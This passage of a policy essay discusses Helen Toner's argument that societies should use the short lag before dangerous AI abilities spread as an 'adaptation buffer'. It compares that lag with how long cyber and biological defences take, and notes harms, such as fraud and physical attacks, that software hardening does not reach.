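In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments should treat the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer". She reasons that matching any particular ability keeps getting cheaper, the same trend that undermines training thresholds, so controls meant to stop terrorists from making a virus must cover more people and machines every year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until officials have to watch anyone with a large enough garden.

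She would still delay the spread of dangerous abilities, but use the delay to prepare. Preparing for cyberattacks means training the people who run power and water systems, putting the newest AI into defensive software, and planning for recovery. Preparing for biological attacks means screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argued for adapting society as well as restricting AI models.

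The buffer is now short, since most estimates put open-weight models only three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The table compares that lag with how long some defences have taken.

| Defence | Time it took or will take | Possible within three to eight months? |
|---|---|---|
| Install an existing patch | Many English hospitals had not done it after two months | Yes, with enough staff |
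| Bring the US DNA policy fully into force | About 11 months from publication | No |
| Develop and release the first covid-19 vaccines | About 11 months from the virus's genome | No |
| Prove a kernel like seL4 correct | Several years | No |
| Replace the chips in data centres | At least five years | No |

The buffer is long enough to install existing defences but too short to invent most new ones, so that slower work has to begin before any model has the dangerous ability. Toner recommends better forecasts for this reason, and she thinks the buffer has already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. She also warns that several threats arriving at once could overwhelm even a serious effort.

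A medical defence has to be deployed as well as invented. As Sotos notes, defenders would have to detect an outbreak, identify the cause, and then develop, test, manufacture, distribute and administer a treatment before the disease took hold. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in time, all seven would succeed less than half the time. Masks and clean indoor air are valuable because they require few of these steps.

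Governments have still been slow to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of agencies, legislators and local bodies that have to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. The suspension of Fable 5 took effect within hours, while the new DNA policy came out 15 months after its deadline.

### Harms that hardening does not reach

Secure software carries out the instructions of authorised users, even when someone has deceived them. If a cloned voice persuades an accountant to send money to a criminal, a bank system proven secure will still make the payment. Fraud causes most of the losses that victims report to the FBI, so much of the damage from cybercrime would continue even if software were perfect. Banks can reduce these losses by delaying large payments or confirming them by phone. Political propaganda has no similar check, because an official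 who could block misleading messages could also block true ones.

A proof about software also doesn't protect against physical attacks. The hackers couldn't take over Little Bird's flight controls, but a soldier could still shoot it down. A verified controller keeps intruders out of a power station's computers, but it doesn't stop a drone carrying explosives from reaching the transformers. Defending against physical attacks requires guards, barriers, spare transformers and enough distance between sites that one attack doesn't disable them all.

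Hardening also protects the people who rely on a target only if its owner wants to protect them. A government that uses AI to persecute its citizens already controls the police databases and phone networks, and secure software would protect its system from those citizens. Criminals can use a verified kernel too, which would make it harder for police to take over their servers as they did Emotet's.
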